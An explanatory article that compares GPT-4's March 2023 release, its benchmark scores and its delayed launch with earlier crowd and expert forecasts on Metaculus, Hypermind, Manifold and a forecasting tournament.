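# GPT-4's 2023 release compared with forecasts and hype

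## What OpenAI released on 14 March 2023, and how to compare it with a forecast

GPT-4 is a large language model that OpenAI, an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, released on 14 March 2023. A language model is a program that learns from a great deal of text to predict what comes next in a passage. It can answer questions, write code or summarize a document by continuing the user's text. GPT-4 accepts images and text but replies only in text. It succeeded the model behind ChatGPT, the chatbot that had made OpenAI famous three and a half months earlier.

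For almost three years before the release, forecasters, researchers and many people on social media predicted when GPT-4 would come out, how large it would be and what it would be able to do. In January 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the "GPT-4 rumor mill" ridiculous (Kahn, 2023, *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says ...*). The record is more mixed than the common summary that GPT-4 beat the careful forecasts and fell short of the popular hype. Careful forecasts disagreed with one another, some came close, and one early forecast put the release too early. Nobody outside OpenAI can properly score the forecasts of GPT-4's size, because the company has never published it.

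### The model and its predecessors

GPT-4 was named as a sequel, and the earlier models shaped what people expected of it. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced GPT-2 in February 2019, with 1.5 billion parameters. A parameter is one of the numbers inside a neural network that training gradually adjusts until the network predicts text well. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3 in May 2020, with 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. Anyone who extrapolated from these two releases would have expected a very large GPT-4 soon.

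OpenAI's next famous product after GPT-3 was ChatGPT, released in late November 2022. It ran on a model from an intermediate series, GPT-3.5, which had finished training in early 2022, according to OpenAI (2022). GPT-4 therefore had two natural baselines. Forecasters who wrote in 2020 or 2021 measured progress from GPT-3. Most of the public had never used GPT-3 and measured from ChatGPT, which was already a good deal better.

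On the day of the release, paying subscribers to ChatGPT Plus could use GPT-4 up to a cap, and software developers could join a waitlist for the programming interface (API), which would let their own programs send text to the model and get text back. OpenAI called image input a research preview and opened it to a single partner, which Kahn identified as Be My Eyes, an app for visually impaired people. This complicates scoring the popular prediction that GPT-4 would accept images. OpenAI's demonstrations showed that it did, but hardly anyone could try the feature.

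OpenAI published a long technical report with the model but left out most of what earlier reports had contained. Brown and colleagues had listed GPT-3's layers, training data and training compute. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omits the model's size, the hardware, the training compute and how OpenAI built the dataset, citing competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist, put competition first when Kahn asked him: "it is simply a competitive environment". Fortune (2023) reported on release day that OpenAI had trained the model on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Jakub Pachocki, one of the researchers, told Kahn that the model's greater size and larger training data seemed to explain part of its improved accuracy, but he gave no figure for either.

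### Reported scores

OpenAI did publish many test results, most of them alongside GPT-3.5's. The table gives a selection. HumanEval is a set of short Python programming tasks, Leetcode is a site of programming exercises, Codeforces is a site for programming contests, and the AMC 10 is an American school mathematics contest. Percentiles compare the model with human test-takers.

| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
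|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple choice, 57 subjects) | 86.4% | 70.0% |
| HumanEval | 67.0% | 48.1% |
| Simulated bar exam | 298 of 400 (about 90th percentile) | 213 of 400 (about 10th percentile) |
| Leetcode, easy | 31 of 41 | 12 of 41 |
| Leetcode, hard | 3 of 45 | 0 of 45 |
| Codeforces rating | 392 (below 5th percentile) | 260 (below 5th percentile) |
| AMC 10 | 30 of 150 (6th–12th percentile) | 36 of 150 (10th–19th percentile) |

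The bar exam result made the headlines, and critics later disputed the percentile. GPT-4's weaker results got less attention. It solved three-quarters of the easy Leetcode problems but one in fifteen of the hard ones, and it did slightly worse than its predecessor on the AMC 10. Its Codeforces rating of 392 needs some care, because the scoring method lowers it. OpenAI ran each model on ten recent contests, with ten attempts per problem, and simulated each contest a hundred times to see where the rating would settle. In roughly half of the simulations the model solved nothing, which counted as a rating of zero in the average. GPT-4's best rating on a single contest was around 1300.

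OpenAI made these measurements itself. It did not train GPT-4 specifically for the exams, but some of the questions were in the training data. For each exam, OpenAI also scored the model without those questions and reported the lower of the two results. About a quarter of the HumanEval tasks overlapped with the training data, and GPT-4 scored 65.6% on the rest, so the overlap made little difference to its HumanEval score.

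In ordinary use, the gap between the two models looked smaller than it does in the table. OpenAI wrote that the difference "can be subtle" in a casual conversation. When the company showed human raters answers from both models to 5,214 real user prompts, without saying which was which, the raters preferred GPT-4's answer on 70.2% of them. That is a clear lead, but a much less dramatic one than a jump from the 10th percentile to the 90th. GPT-4 still made up facts, though less often, and scored 19 percentage points above the latest GPT-3.5 on OpenAI's internal tests of factual accuracy.

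Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single index. GPT-4 led that index for roughly a year, longer than any model since. Models of 2026 can complete much longer tasks. Epoch AI's *GPT-4 (Mar 2023)* lists the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate as 5 minutes 22 seconds for GPT-4 and 17 hours 25 minutes for the best model.

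### Size, training compute and two tests

Rumors about GPT-4 mostly concerned its parameter count, which measures size but doesn't directly measure ability. Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train the model, is more informative. It depends on the number of parameters and the amount of training text, which developers count in tokens (words or pieces of words). OpenAI equated 32,768 tokens, the most that the larger version of GPT-4 could handle at once, with about 50 pages.

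Brown and colleagues show how the pieces fit together. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again, so the total is six operations per parameter per token:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

GPT-3 had 174.6 billion parameters, which rounds to 175 billion, and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Six times the product of these numbers is about 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. The formula assumes that the model uses every parameter for every token, which is true of GPT-3 but not of all designs. A forecast of parameter count alone doesn't determine training compute, because a developer can use ten times the compute by training a model with ten times the parameters on the same amount of text, or a model of the same size on ten times the text.

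Two tests come up often in the forecasts of ability. One is MMLU, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). It has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25% on average. Untrained people whom the researchers hired online scored 34.5%. The researchers estimated expert performance at about 89.8%, partly from strong candidates' results in the real exams and partly from what they call an educated guess. GPT-3 scored 43.9%. The three smaller versions of GPT-3 that they tested all scored close to 25%, so a forecaster who had seen only those results would have had no reason to expect the largest version's score.

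MATH is harder and isn't multiple choice. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021), with 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, including the AMC 10. The model has to write a final answer, which a program checks against the correct one. The models of 2021 scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. The researchers also gave a few university students an hour to solve 20 of the problems without a calculator. One who disliked mathematics got 40%, and a three-time gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues extended the trend they saw across model sizes, calculated that a model would need around 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%, and concluded that progress would require new methods.

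OpenAI mixed some of MATH's training problems into GPT-4's training data. Its results tables include no MATH score, so anyone checking a MATH forecast against GPT-4 needs a score from another source.

### Reading a forecast

To judge whether GPT-4 was "better than expected", we need to know who expected what, and when. The baseline is what a named person or group expected at a stated date. The date matters because good forecasters update their predictions. Even a very accurate prediction from the week before a release may be almost no evidence of how foreseeable the release was two years earlier.

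Many of the baselines for GPT-4 come from forecasting platforms, which are websites that collect probability forecasts on questions with written rules for deciding the answer. On Metaculus, one of the best known, the headline figure is the median of users' forecasts, weighted toward recent ones. Users answer yes-or-no questions with a probability between 0.1% and 99.9%. For questions about a date or a number, they give a probability distribution over the possible answers.

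In an invented example, a forecaster predicts, a year ahead, what percentage the best model will score on a new test. She thinks there is a 25% chance that the score will be below 58, a 50% chance of below 66, a 75% chance of below 72 and a 90% chance of below 80. Her median is 66, with half of her probability on either side. Her interquartile range, the middle half of her probability, runs from 58 to 72. A year later the best model scores 80.

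The signed surprise is the outcome minus the median, here 80 − 66 = +14 points. It has a direction as well as a size, which matters when the whole dispute is over whether GPT-4 came in above or below expectations. The percentile of the outcome is the share of the forecast's probability that lay below what happened, here 90. A value of 50 would mean that the outcome hit the median exactly. (This is a different use of the word from the bar exam's 90th percentile, which compares the model with human candidates.)

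We need both the signed surprise and the percentile because the same miss counts more heavily against a narrower forecast. Suppose a colleague of hers also had a median of 66 but was much less sure, with an interquartile range from 50 to 80. His signed surprise is also +14, but the outcome is at his 75th percentile. He had given a score that high a one-in-four chance, compared with her one in ten.

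The sign of a surprise is easy to misread for dates, because a positive surprise means the event came later than the median forecast. When progress is slower than expected, surprises are positive for dates and negative for test scores.

Comparing a forecast with GPT-4 alone can't show whether the forecaster is good in general. That depends on her calibration. If she is well calibrated, events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and outcomes land inside her interquartile ranges about half the time. (Models can be calibrated too. OpenAI found that GPT-4's confidence in its answers to MMLU questions closely matched its accuracy after the initial training, but less closely after the later training that made it a usable assistant.) Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will see about one outcome in twenty land above her 95th percentile, so judging calibration takes many forecasts,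 and GPT-4 was one release. Its scores on different tests don't count as many separate outcomes, since a model that turns out stronger than expected will probably beat the forecasts on several tests at once.

The predictions about GPT-4 also differ in how well anyone can check them. Predictions of its release date are the easiest to check, because everyone agrees on when it came out. Predicted test scores are harder, because scores depend on how the tester ran the test. Predictions of performance calculated from smaller models need to be compared with a measured result, and for the most precise of them OpenAI made both the prediction and the measurement. Forecasts of GPT-4's size can be compared only with leaked figures. Predictions in words about what it would or would not be able to do give no median to compare with the outcome, so judging them depends heavily on how one reads them.

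## The release date against the dates people predicted

GPT-4 was released almost seven months later than a forecast from the summer of 2021 had predicted. But it came at least seven weeks earlier than Metaculus users expected in February 2023, and four days earlier than they predicted in their last forecast before the release.

### The forecast of 2021

GPT-3 came fifteen months after GPT-2. The same gap would have put GPT-4 in August 2021, but forecasters that summer already expected a longer wait. On 18 June 2021 Matthew Barnett opened a question on Metaculus, *If GPT-4 is created, when will it be announced?* (Barnett, 2021), and 37 people answered it before it closed on 1 September. Their median forecast was 21 August 2022, with an interquartile range from 5 April to 26 November 2022.

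GPT-4 was released 205 days later than forecast. The release came 108 days after the end of the interquartile range, so the forecasters had given a wait that long less than a one-in-four chance. The miss was clear but not extreme for a small crowd that made its last forecasts eighteen months before the release.

Metaculus never scored these forecasts. On 1 January 2023, ten weeks before GPT-4 came out, it resolved the question as "Ambiguous", its ruling for questions it cannot settle. It gave no reason on the question's page. GPT-4 had not yet been released, so the ruling can't have come from a dispute about the release date. The 1 January date suggests that a deadline in the rules had expired, but that is a guess. The figure of +205 days was calculated afterwards and is not an official result.

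### Seven months between training and release

In the system card, a safety document attached to the technical report, OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 finished training in August 2022. The 2021 forecasters' median date for the release fell in that same month, which was partly luck, since their interquartile range was almost eight months wide. They did not anticipate how long OpenAI would wait to release the finished model. The wait lasted between 195 and 225 days, depending on the day in August when training ended, and the forecasters' median date was too early by about the same amount.

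OpenAI attributed much of the wait to safety work. In August 2022 it began recruiting outside experts to look for ways to make the model produce harmful or false answers, and it eventually worked with more than 50 of them. OpenAI used their findings from early versions to retrain the model and improve the systems around it. The company said it spent six months on "safety research, risk assessment, and iteration" before the launch, and that some safety testing had begun earlier, on unfinished versions. It was still testing the launch version internally on 10 March, four days before the release.

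One reason OpenAI gave for taking those months was "acceleration risk", its term for the possibility that a powerful new model could push rival developers to hurry, lower their safety standards and bring forward more advanced AI. OpenAI asked people with strong records in forecasting competitions how changing the timing, the publicity or the way it sold access would affect this risk. They predicted that delaying the launch by another six months would reduce acceleration, and that a quieter launch than GPT-3's would too.

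OpenAI did not wait the extra six months, which would have moved the release to September 2023, so no one can score the forecasters' prediction about a delay. The system card gives the direction of their answers but no probabilities, so we also can't tell how much they thought a delay would help. OpenAI called its method of forecasting acceleration experimental. It also noted from its recent launches that keeping publicity low has a limited effect when anyone can easily try a model's new abilities.

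As the wait for GPT-4's release went on, a growing number of outsiders knew that the model existed and what it was like. One of them, who ran a company named Waymark, describes in *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* how OpenAI emailed access to the model one evening in August 2022. When Metaculus users began a new round of forecasts that December, some people had already had access to GPT-4 for four months.

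### GPT-4 inside Bing

Members of the public were also using GPT-4 before the announcement, without being told, through the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine Bing. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, presented this new version of Bing on 7 February 2023. Mollman (2023) described it at the time as "powered by ChatGPT". According to Neowin (2023), Microsoft would say only that the chatbot used the company's own Prometheus model together with something new and "next-generation".

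On 14 March, after OpenAI announced GPT-4, Microsoft vice president Yusuf Mehdi confirmed that Bing had been running an early version of the model for five weeks. GeekWire wrote that this had been "largely assumed but never confirmed".

Bets from those weeks suggest that the assumption was less widespread than that. On the forecasting platform Manifold, users bet play money on the answers to questions, and the price of a "yes" serves as the crowd's probability. According to *How well did Manifold predict GPT-4?*, an article by one of the platform's employees, the market on whether Bing's chatbot was GPT-4 hovered at a "stubborn 50-60%". It was GPT-4, so the traders did barely better than a coin toss. Some of them may have been fairly sure of this but doubted that Microsoft would ever admit it, which would also have held the price down.

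Bing began using GPT-4 before February, in India. In November 2022, a week before ChatGPT launched, a user there complained about a Bing chatbot named Sydney, as Fortune reported the following February. Microsoft told Semafor that it had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020, "based on earlier models". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, later said in a New York Times story carried by the NZ Herald that some OpenAI employees believed the 2022 tests had included the unreleased GPT-4. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, denied this and said the tests had used no OpenAI models.

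Microsoft has since reversed that denial and confirmed that it tested GPT-4 in Bing in India, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), which summarizes a New Yorker investigation. The investigation also found that Microsoft went ahead against OpenAI's advice and without clearance from the safety board the two companies had set up to review such releases. On the wider launch, the Lokmat Times, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about the risks of putting an unreleased GPT-4 into Bing too early.

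OpenAI may well have spent the wait on safety, as it said, but its partner was already giving the model to the public during part of that time.

Three dates could count as GPT-4's arrival. OpenAI finished training it in August 2022. Microsoft put it into Bing without naming it, first in tests in India and then in the preview of 7 February 2023. OpenAI announced it on 14 March. Barnett had asked about the announcement, so the surprise for that forecast is +205 days. If the question had been when people outside the companies could use the model, the surprise would be +170 days measured to the Bing preview, and smaller measured to the Indian tests.

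### What people expected that winter

In late 2022, there was a rumor that GPT-4 would come soon. *gpt-4 prediction*, a skeptical blog post from before the release, repeated the rumor that OpenAI would release it in early 2023, which proved correct. In late 2022, traders on Manifold thought a quick release was likely, but they became somewhat less confident as the new year began.

In a January interview, Altman declined to give a release date and said that OpenAI would release GPT-4 once it was confident it could do so safely and responsibly.

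The following month, Metaculus users gave a 50% chance that GPT-4 would be out by May 2023 and about a 93% chance that it would be out by the end of the year, according to Stephen McAleese's *GPT-4 Predictions* (2023), a post on what GPT-4 would be like. "By May" could mean the first or the last day of the month, so the signed surprise is between −48 and −78 days, which means GPT-4 came out seven to eleven weeks earlier than this baseline.

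For most of that February, people in the Bing preview were already talking to GPT-4. The Metaculus users were forecasting an announcement, so this doesn't make their forecast wrong, but it shows how little they could learn from public evidence. The rumor was more accurate than their forecast here, but it is hard to give it much credit because "early 2023" covers several months, nobody attached a probability to it, and people who repeat rumors don't have to report how often their others came true.

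The Manifold employee noticed bets on "yes" throughout February that were unusually large for the release-date markets. At a Manifold party in San Francisco and at a regular dinner, the employee also met people who said they were trading on inside information about GPT-4. One of them had reportedly bet everything on a release by a certain date and lost when OpenAI postponed the launch.

This is party talk relayed by an employee of the platform, who couldn't match the people to the bets because they traded from anonymous accounts. The employee also pointed out that a clever insider would avoid causing a sudden jump in price. A large bet placed all at once drives the price up, so the trader pays more for the later shares. A standing order to buy at just above the current price is cheaper and barely moves the price. Price jumps, or the lack of them, are therefore weak evidence of whether anyone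 had inside knowledge. If the story of the losing trader is true, it also shows that inside knowledge can fail, because the trader knew OpenAI's plan and the plan changed.

### Andreas Braun's remark

The disclosure that moved the markets most visibly was accidental. On 9 March 2023, Microsoft Germany held an online and in-person event about AI for business customers. Silke Hahn, an editor at the German technology news outlet Heise, attended and reported in *GPT-4 is coming next week* (2023) that the company's chief technology officer, Andreas Braun, mentioned "rather casually" that "we will introduce GPT-4 next week". He added that there would be multimodal models, which handle more than text, and gave video as an example.

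Braun correctly predicted the week of GPT-4's release but was wrong about the video. The Decoder's *GPT-4 reveal* noted that Microsoft would not comment on the launch rumors. In Hahn's report, Braun named only the week, but *OpenAI Hints at Upcoming GPT-4 Large Language Model Release Date* (2023), on the news site Voicebot, said the release would come at a Microsoft event on 16 March. OpenAI released the model two days earlier.

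Manifold's release-date market jumped after the news. Metaculus also had a question, *When will GPT-4 be announced?* (dschwarz, 2022), which opened on 27 December 2022 and drew 129 forecasters. Its final median was 18 March 2023, with an interquartile range from 13 to 29 March. GPT-4 was announced on 14 March, four days before the median and between the 25th and 50th percentiles.

### Why the last forecast is a poor baseline

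The final Metaculus median was four days off. Its accuracy mostly reflects how quickly users took in a leak, and anyone who had read Hahn's article on 9 March could have done as well.

The details of the final forecast support the same conclusion. When the question resolved on the morning of 14 March, a quarter of the forecast's probability was on dates before 13 March, which had already passed without a release. Half was on dates after 18 March, beyond the week that Braun had named. People following the news closely are unlikely to have spread their probability that way. More likely, the figure combined recent forecasts with old ones that users hadn't updated. Giving recent forecasts extra weight reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. So the median was close to the actual date partly because forecasts that were too early offset others that were too late.

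Metaculus' *In 2023 will OpenAI release GPT-4?* had 151 forecasters and ended at 99.9%, the site's maximum. That final figure was hardly a forecast, and the 93% that McAleese recorded in February is much more useful because the outcome was still uncertain when users gave it.

A fairer comparison would use the forecast as it stood at a moment fixed in advance. Metaculus does this for one of its scores, and for the question that opened in December it used 29 December 2022, two days after the opening. At that point only OpenAI, Microsoft and their testers had private information, and OpenAI may not have settled on a day. However, the question's page shows the final median, and the closest dated substitute for an early one is McAleese's reading from February. If the two figures are comparable, the median moved six to ten weeks earlier in about a month, and Braun's remark is the most likely cause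 of most of that shift.

| Baseline | Date made | Median | Signed surprise | Percentile of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users, Barnett's question | June to September 2021 | 21 August 2022 | +205 days | above 75 |
| Metaculus users, as read by McAleese | February 2023 | May 2023 | −48 to −78 days | below 50 |
| Metaculus users, dschwarz's question, final forecast | by 14 March 2023 | 18 March 2023 | −4 days | between 25 and 50 |

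The sign changes between the first row and the second partly because of when the forecasts were made, though forecasters may also have grown too pessimistic after the long wait. Nobody could sensibly predict a past date while GPT-4 was unreleased, so a forecast made in mid-February 2023 could be too early by at most four weeks but too late by years. Forecasts made shortly before an event tend to be too late for this reason alone, however good the forecasters are. The forecasters of 2021 could have missed by a long way in either direction, and they expected GPT-4 too soon.

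## Test scores against the forecasts of crowds and experts

In the summer of 2021, Metaculus users expected GPT-4 to be released earlier than it was, while forecasters on another platform predicted test scores that proved far too low. The forecasters learned this a year later, before GPT-4's release, and most people who forecast the same tests again predicted higher scores. Some of these new predictions were close to GPT-4's results, and others were still far too low.

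### The contest of 2021

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned the forecasts in August 2021 from Hypermind, a platform that pays its forecasters for accurate probabilities. His research group asked the forecasters to predict the best score any AI system would reach on each of four tests by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The tests were MMLU, MATH, a test of how well models recognize what happens in a video, and a test of how well they handle images altered to fool them.

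None of these questions was about GPT-4. Any model from any developer could set the record. (Stephen McAleese's later estimate, which he calculated from scaling laws, was for GPT-4 itself.)

The crowd's median forecasts for June 2022 were 57.1% on MMLU and 12.7% on MATH. Steinhardt, whose group had helped to create MATH, wrote that the trend implied by the MATH forecasts "just seems wild to me". The best MATH score at the time was 6.9%, and the crowd expected 21% by 2023, 31% by 2024 and 52% by 2025.

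The actual scores in June 2022 were 67.5% on MMLU and 50.3% on MATH. These were 10.4 and 37.6 points above the crowd's forecasts, and both fell outside its 90% intervals. In *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, Steinhardt (2022) told a workshop later that year that progress on MATH had been much faster than predicted. On the altered images, however, the forecasters were too high. They expected 70.4%, and the best model scored 66.6%.

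Two models caused the misses. DeepMind's Chinchilla set the MMLU record in March 2022. Google's Minerva, a general language model trained further on scientific papers and mathematical web pages, set the MATH record, and Google published it on 30 June 2022, the day of the deadline. If Google had published it a day later, the official MATH score would have been far lower and the forecasters would have seemed much more accurate.

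Better-paid forecasters were also too cautious. The crowd forecasters may not have tried very hard, since the prize money was $5,000 per test, spread over four years and 60 to 70 people, or about $80 each. Steinhardt had also paid around $2,500 to Samotsvety, a small group with a strong forecasting record, to predict the best MATH score in 2026. Minerva scored 50.3% four years before that date, which was at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast.

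### What the miss did to the next forecasts

On 4 July 2022, four days after Minerva appeared, Metaculus opened the question *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022). The background text of a matching question, *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025*, described the 2022 MMLU result as "significantly outside forecasters' prediction intervals". When Steinhardt made his forecasts that month, he treated his past underestimates as a reason to predict higher scores.

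The effect is clearest on Hypermind, where the median forecast for the June 2023 MATH score rose from 21% in 2021 to 64.1% by mid-July 2022.

The best qualifying score in June 2023 was 69.6%, from a model built on GPT-4. That was 48.6 percentage points above the 2021 forecast for that date, and higher than even the 2021 forecast for 2025. It was only 5.5 points above the forecast made in July 2022. The crowd had closed almost nine-tenths of the gap before anyone published a GPT-4 score, mainly because of Minerva.

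### How Steinhardt arrived at 82% on MMLU

On 17 July 2022, Steinhardt registered his forecasts for June 2023 after a one-hour exercise with his research group. He also published his reasoning, so readers can check whether he was right for the right reasons.

He began with the pace of progress. The record on MMLU had been rising by roughly 1.2 points a month. He assumed that over the next year it would rise three-quarters as fast:

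12 months × 1.2 points × 0.75 = 10.8 points

Next he looked at what developers could gain by combining two models that already existed. Chinchilla held the overall record of 67.5%, but Minerva was much better at the science and mathematics subjects, which make up 19 of the 57. On those, Minerva scored 75.0% and Chinchilla 54.9%. A model with the strengths of both would gain

(75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 6.7 points

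and so reach 74.2%. Steinhardt gave a 65% chance that somebody would train such a model within the year. It wasn't certain, because Chinchilla and Minerva came from separate organizations.

Starting from 74.2%, he estimated the gain in two ways. Other improvements that looked easy might add 5 points, for 79.2%, while the pace of progress would add 10.8, for 85%. He leaned towards 83%, then allowed for the possibility of little progress. Language models that set records across the board had appeared about 1.7 times a year since 2019. If such releases come at random at that rate, the chance of a year without one is e^−1.7, or about 18%. This lowered his median to 82%, with an interquartile range from 77% to 89%.

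Adding 10.8 points to 74.2% may count some progress twice, because the 10.8 points came from the historical pace, which presumably already included gains like those from merging Chinchilla and Minerva. Starting from the actual record of 67.5% would have given 78.3%, but Steinhardt's higher figure of 85% was closer to the result.

GPT-4 scored 86.4%, 4.4 points above Steinhardt's median forecast and at his 66th percentile. The Metaculus crowd's forecast on the same day was very similar to his, if anything slightly higher. Hypermind's median was 72.5%, which Steinhardt said at the time looked too low because combining Minerva's strengths with Chinchilla's would, on paper, give a higher score. Hypermind's forecasters could revise their forecasts until 14 August, but GPT-4's score was still far outside their final distribution.

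In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) graded his reasoning about MMLU "fairly good". He had expected the gains to come from better language models in general rather than from work aimed at the test, and they did. GPT-4 got its score with five worked examples in the prompt and no special training. He had also expected some help from prompts that make a model reason step by step, and possibly from letting it look things up, but OpenAI's result used neither. He concluded that scale accounted for most of the gain and that he had probably underrated it a little. That is plausible, but it is a guess, because OpenAI has kept the model's size and training data secret.

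### One release date

When Steinhardt and the others made these forecasts, OpenAI was within weeks of finishing GPT-4's training. Without knowing it, they were in large part predicting whether OpenAI would publish a score by 30 June 2023.

OpenAI released GPT-4 three and a half months before the deadline. If it had waited another six months, a delay it had asked forecasters about, GPT-4 would have come out too late to count. Google's Flan-PaLM had reached 75.2% in October 2022, less than three points above Hypermind's median. Other developers might well have scored higher by June, so this doesn't make the Hypermind forecast right. Still, a good part of its error depended on one company's timetable, just as the error in the 2022 MATH forecast had depended on Google publishing on the last possible day.

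### Which MATH score counts

OpenAI's own results didn't include a MATH score, so the 69.6% comes from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), which OpenAI researchers published in May, a month before the deadline.

The researchers started with the base version of GPT-4, before the training that turned it into an assistant, and trained it further on about 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text. Then they had it write solutions to MATH's training problems, kept those with the correct final answer, and trained it on them for one pass so that it would write one step per line. They generated up to 1,860 solutions to each test problem and compared ways of choosing among them.

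The simplest way to choose among solutions is a majority vote, which takes the most common final answer and produced the 69.6%. A better way was to train another model to judge solutions, using people's ratings of each step, and pick the solution it rated highest, which produced 78.2%.

The higher score didn't count because the forecasting rules barred any model trained on the test set. Lightman and colleagues had trained the judging model on 4,500 of MATH's test problems, keeping only 500 for the evaluation. Steinhardt, who applied the rule, was also one of the forecasters, and had said beforehand that doing both jobs was "a bit sketchy".

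The choice between the two scores changes the sign of the surprise. Steinhardt's median for MATH was 73%, so a result of 69.6% is 3.4 points below it, at his 41st percentile. It is also 4.4 points below the Metaculus median of 74%. A result of 78.2% would be 5.2 points above Steinhardt's median, at about his 64th percentile if we interpolate between the points he published. Both scores are comfortably within the range he expected. With only 500 problems, chance in the selection of problems can easily shift a score by two points, so a gap of three or four points shouldn't be given much weight.

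Neither figure measures the version of GPT-4 released to the public. ChatGPT subscribers got one attempt per problem, from a model without the extra mathematical training. Majority voting alone had raised Minerva's score by almost 17 points, so GPT-4's score on single attempts was probably well below 69.6%.

Steinhardt also guessed at the reasons for GPT-4's improvement over Minerva, from 50.3% to 69.6%. He attributed 4 points to a better balance between size and training text, 5 to greater size, 2 to more training data, and 8 to the training on correct solutions. He subtracted 1 point because GPT-4 had seen less specialized mathematical text than Minerva had. These estimates add up to 18 points, 1.3 less than the actual rise.

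Steinhardt guessed that 8 points came from a step that Lightman and colleagues meant only to teach the model a layout. He thought it did more because a similar technique had raised another model's score on grade-school math problems from 74% to 82% in an earlier experiment. Nobody ran GPT-4 with and without each ingredient, so his breakdown can't be checked. He graded his MATH reasoning "good but not great", slightly below his MMLU reasoning, partly because he had forgotten that bigger models usually get more training data.

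### Superforecasters and AI experts

A larger group forecast the same two tests in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The tournament had 169 participants, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. They included experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons or pandemics, as well as superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate predictions. Participants made forecasts, argued with one another, and could then revise their forecasts.

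In their initial forecasts, around July, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance of a MATH score above 55% in 2024. Minerva had just scored 50.3%, but many of them had evidently not heard about it. The AI experts' initial forecasts were much higher, though it is hard to say whether the experts understood the field better or had seen the news in time. By the final stage, their median forecast for 2024 was 80%, almost the same as the 80.7% that Steinhardt had forecast on his own.

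The results came in long after GPT-4. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, which summarizes its 2025 accuracy report, gives the probability that each group had put on what happened:

| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| AI gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

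For the three tests, the figures are probably the chances each group gave to a score at least that high. If so, the MMLU outcome was at about the experts' 75th percentile and the superforecasters' 93rd. The experts were too low by an ordinary amount. The superforecasters were too low on all four items in the table, but these are not four independent errors, since GPT-4's scores on different tests are related.

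These numbers can't be used to judge GPT-4's release, because the participants forecast scores for 2024. By then developers had had more than a year to improve on GPT-4, and on MATH they did so by a wide margin. The best score by 1 January 2025 was 94.8%, according to another Metaculus question, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021). The Metaculus crowd of July 2022 had forecast slightly too high a score for 2023, but its median forecast for June 2025 was 88%, well below the best score half a year earlier.

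GPT-4 had more effect on the outcome for MMLU. Its score of 86.4%, published on 14 March 2023, ruled out every forecast of a lower record for 2024, because a record can't go down.

### Why the forecasts were so far apart

Hypermind and Metaculus users answered the same question about MMLU scores under the same rules in the same summer, but their median forecasts were about ten points apart. Participants have suggested several reasons.

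Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution a forecaster could enter. Eli Lifland, who competed in 2021, complained that the limit made his forecasts and the crowd's much narrower than they should have been. He later estimated a 40% chance that, without it, the 2022 MMLU result would have been inside his 90% interval. The limit could explain why results kept landing outside Hypermind's range. It does much less to explain a median of 72.5%, because a forecaster who expected 82% could center a narrow distribution there. Lifland also thought the 2022 MATH result would very probably have been above the range of his forecast even without the limit.

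Another suggestion, from a participant who commented on *AI forecasting two years in*, was that the Hypermind figures included old forecasts that people had never updated. These can't have had a large effect on the MATH median, since it had climbed from 21% to 64.1%, but they may have held the MMLU median down somewhat. Old forecasts also remain on Metaculus, as they did in its last release-date forecast. In Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset*, the median for June 2023 ended at 86.61%, almost exactly GPT-4's score, yet a quarter of the probability was still on results below 85.59%, which GPT-4's score had made impossible.

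There is better evidence for the same participant's view that Hypermind's traders were less informed. The 74.2% figure could be worked out from two published results with some arithmetic. Steinhardt had publicly posted the calculation four weeks before Hypermind's forecasts closed, and remarked that the crowd's forecast looked too low. Forecasters who followed the field would have needed a reason to predict a lower figure.

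The tournament results support the same conclusion. Over all 38 questions with known answers, the Forecasting Research Institute found practically no difference in accuracy between superforecasters and experts working in their own fields. So the superforecasters were worse on these AI questions but not in general. The comparison is limited because, as *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* acknowledges, the tournament included few AI experts. Experts who volunteer for a forecasting contest may also be better at forecasting than their colleagues.

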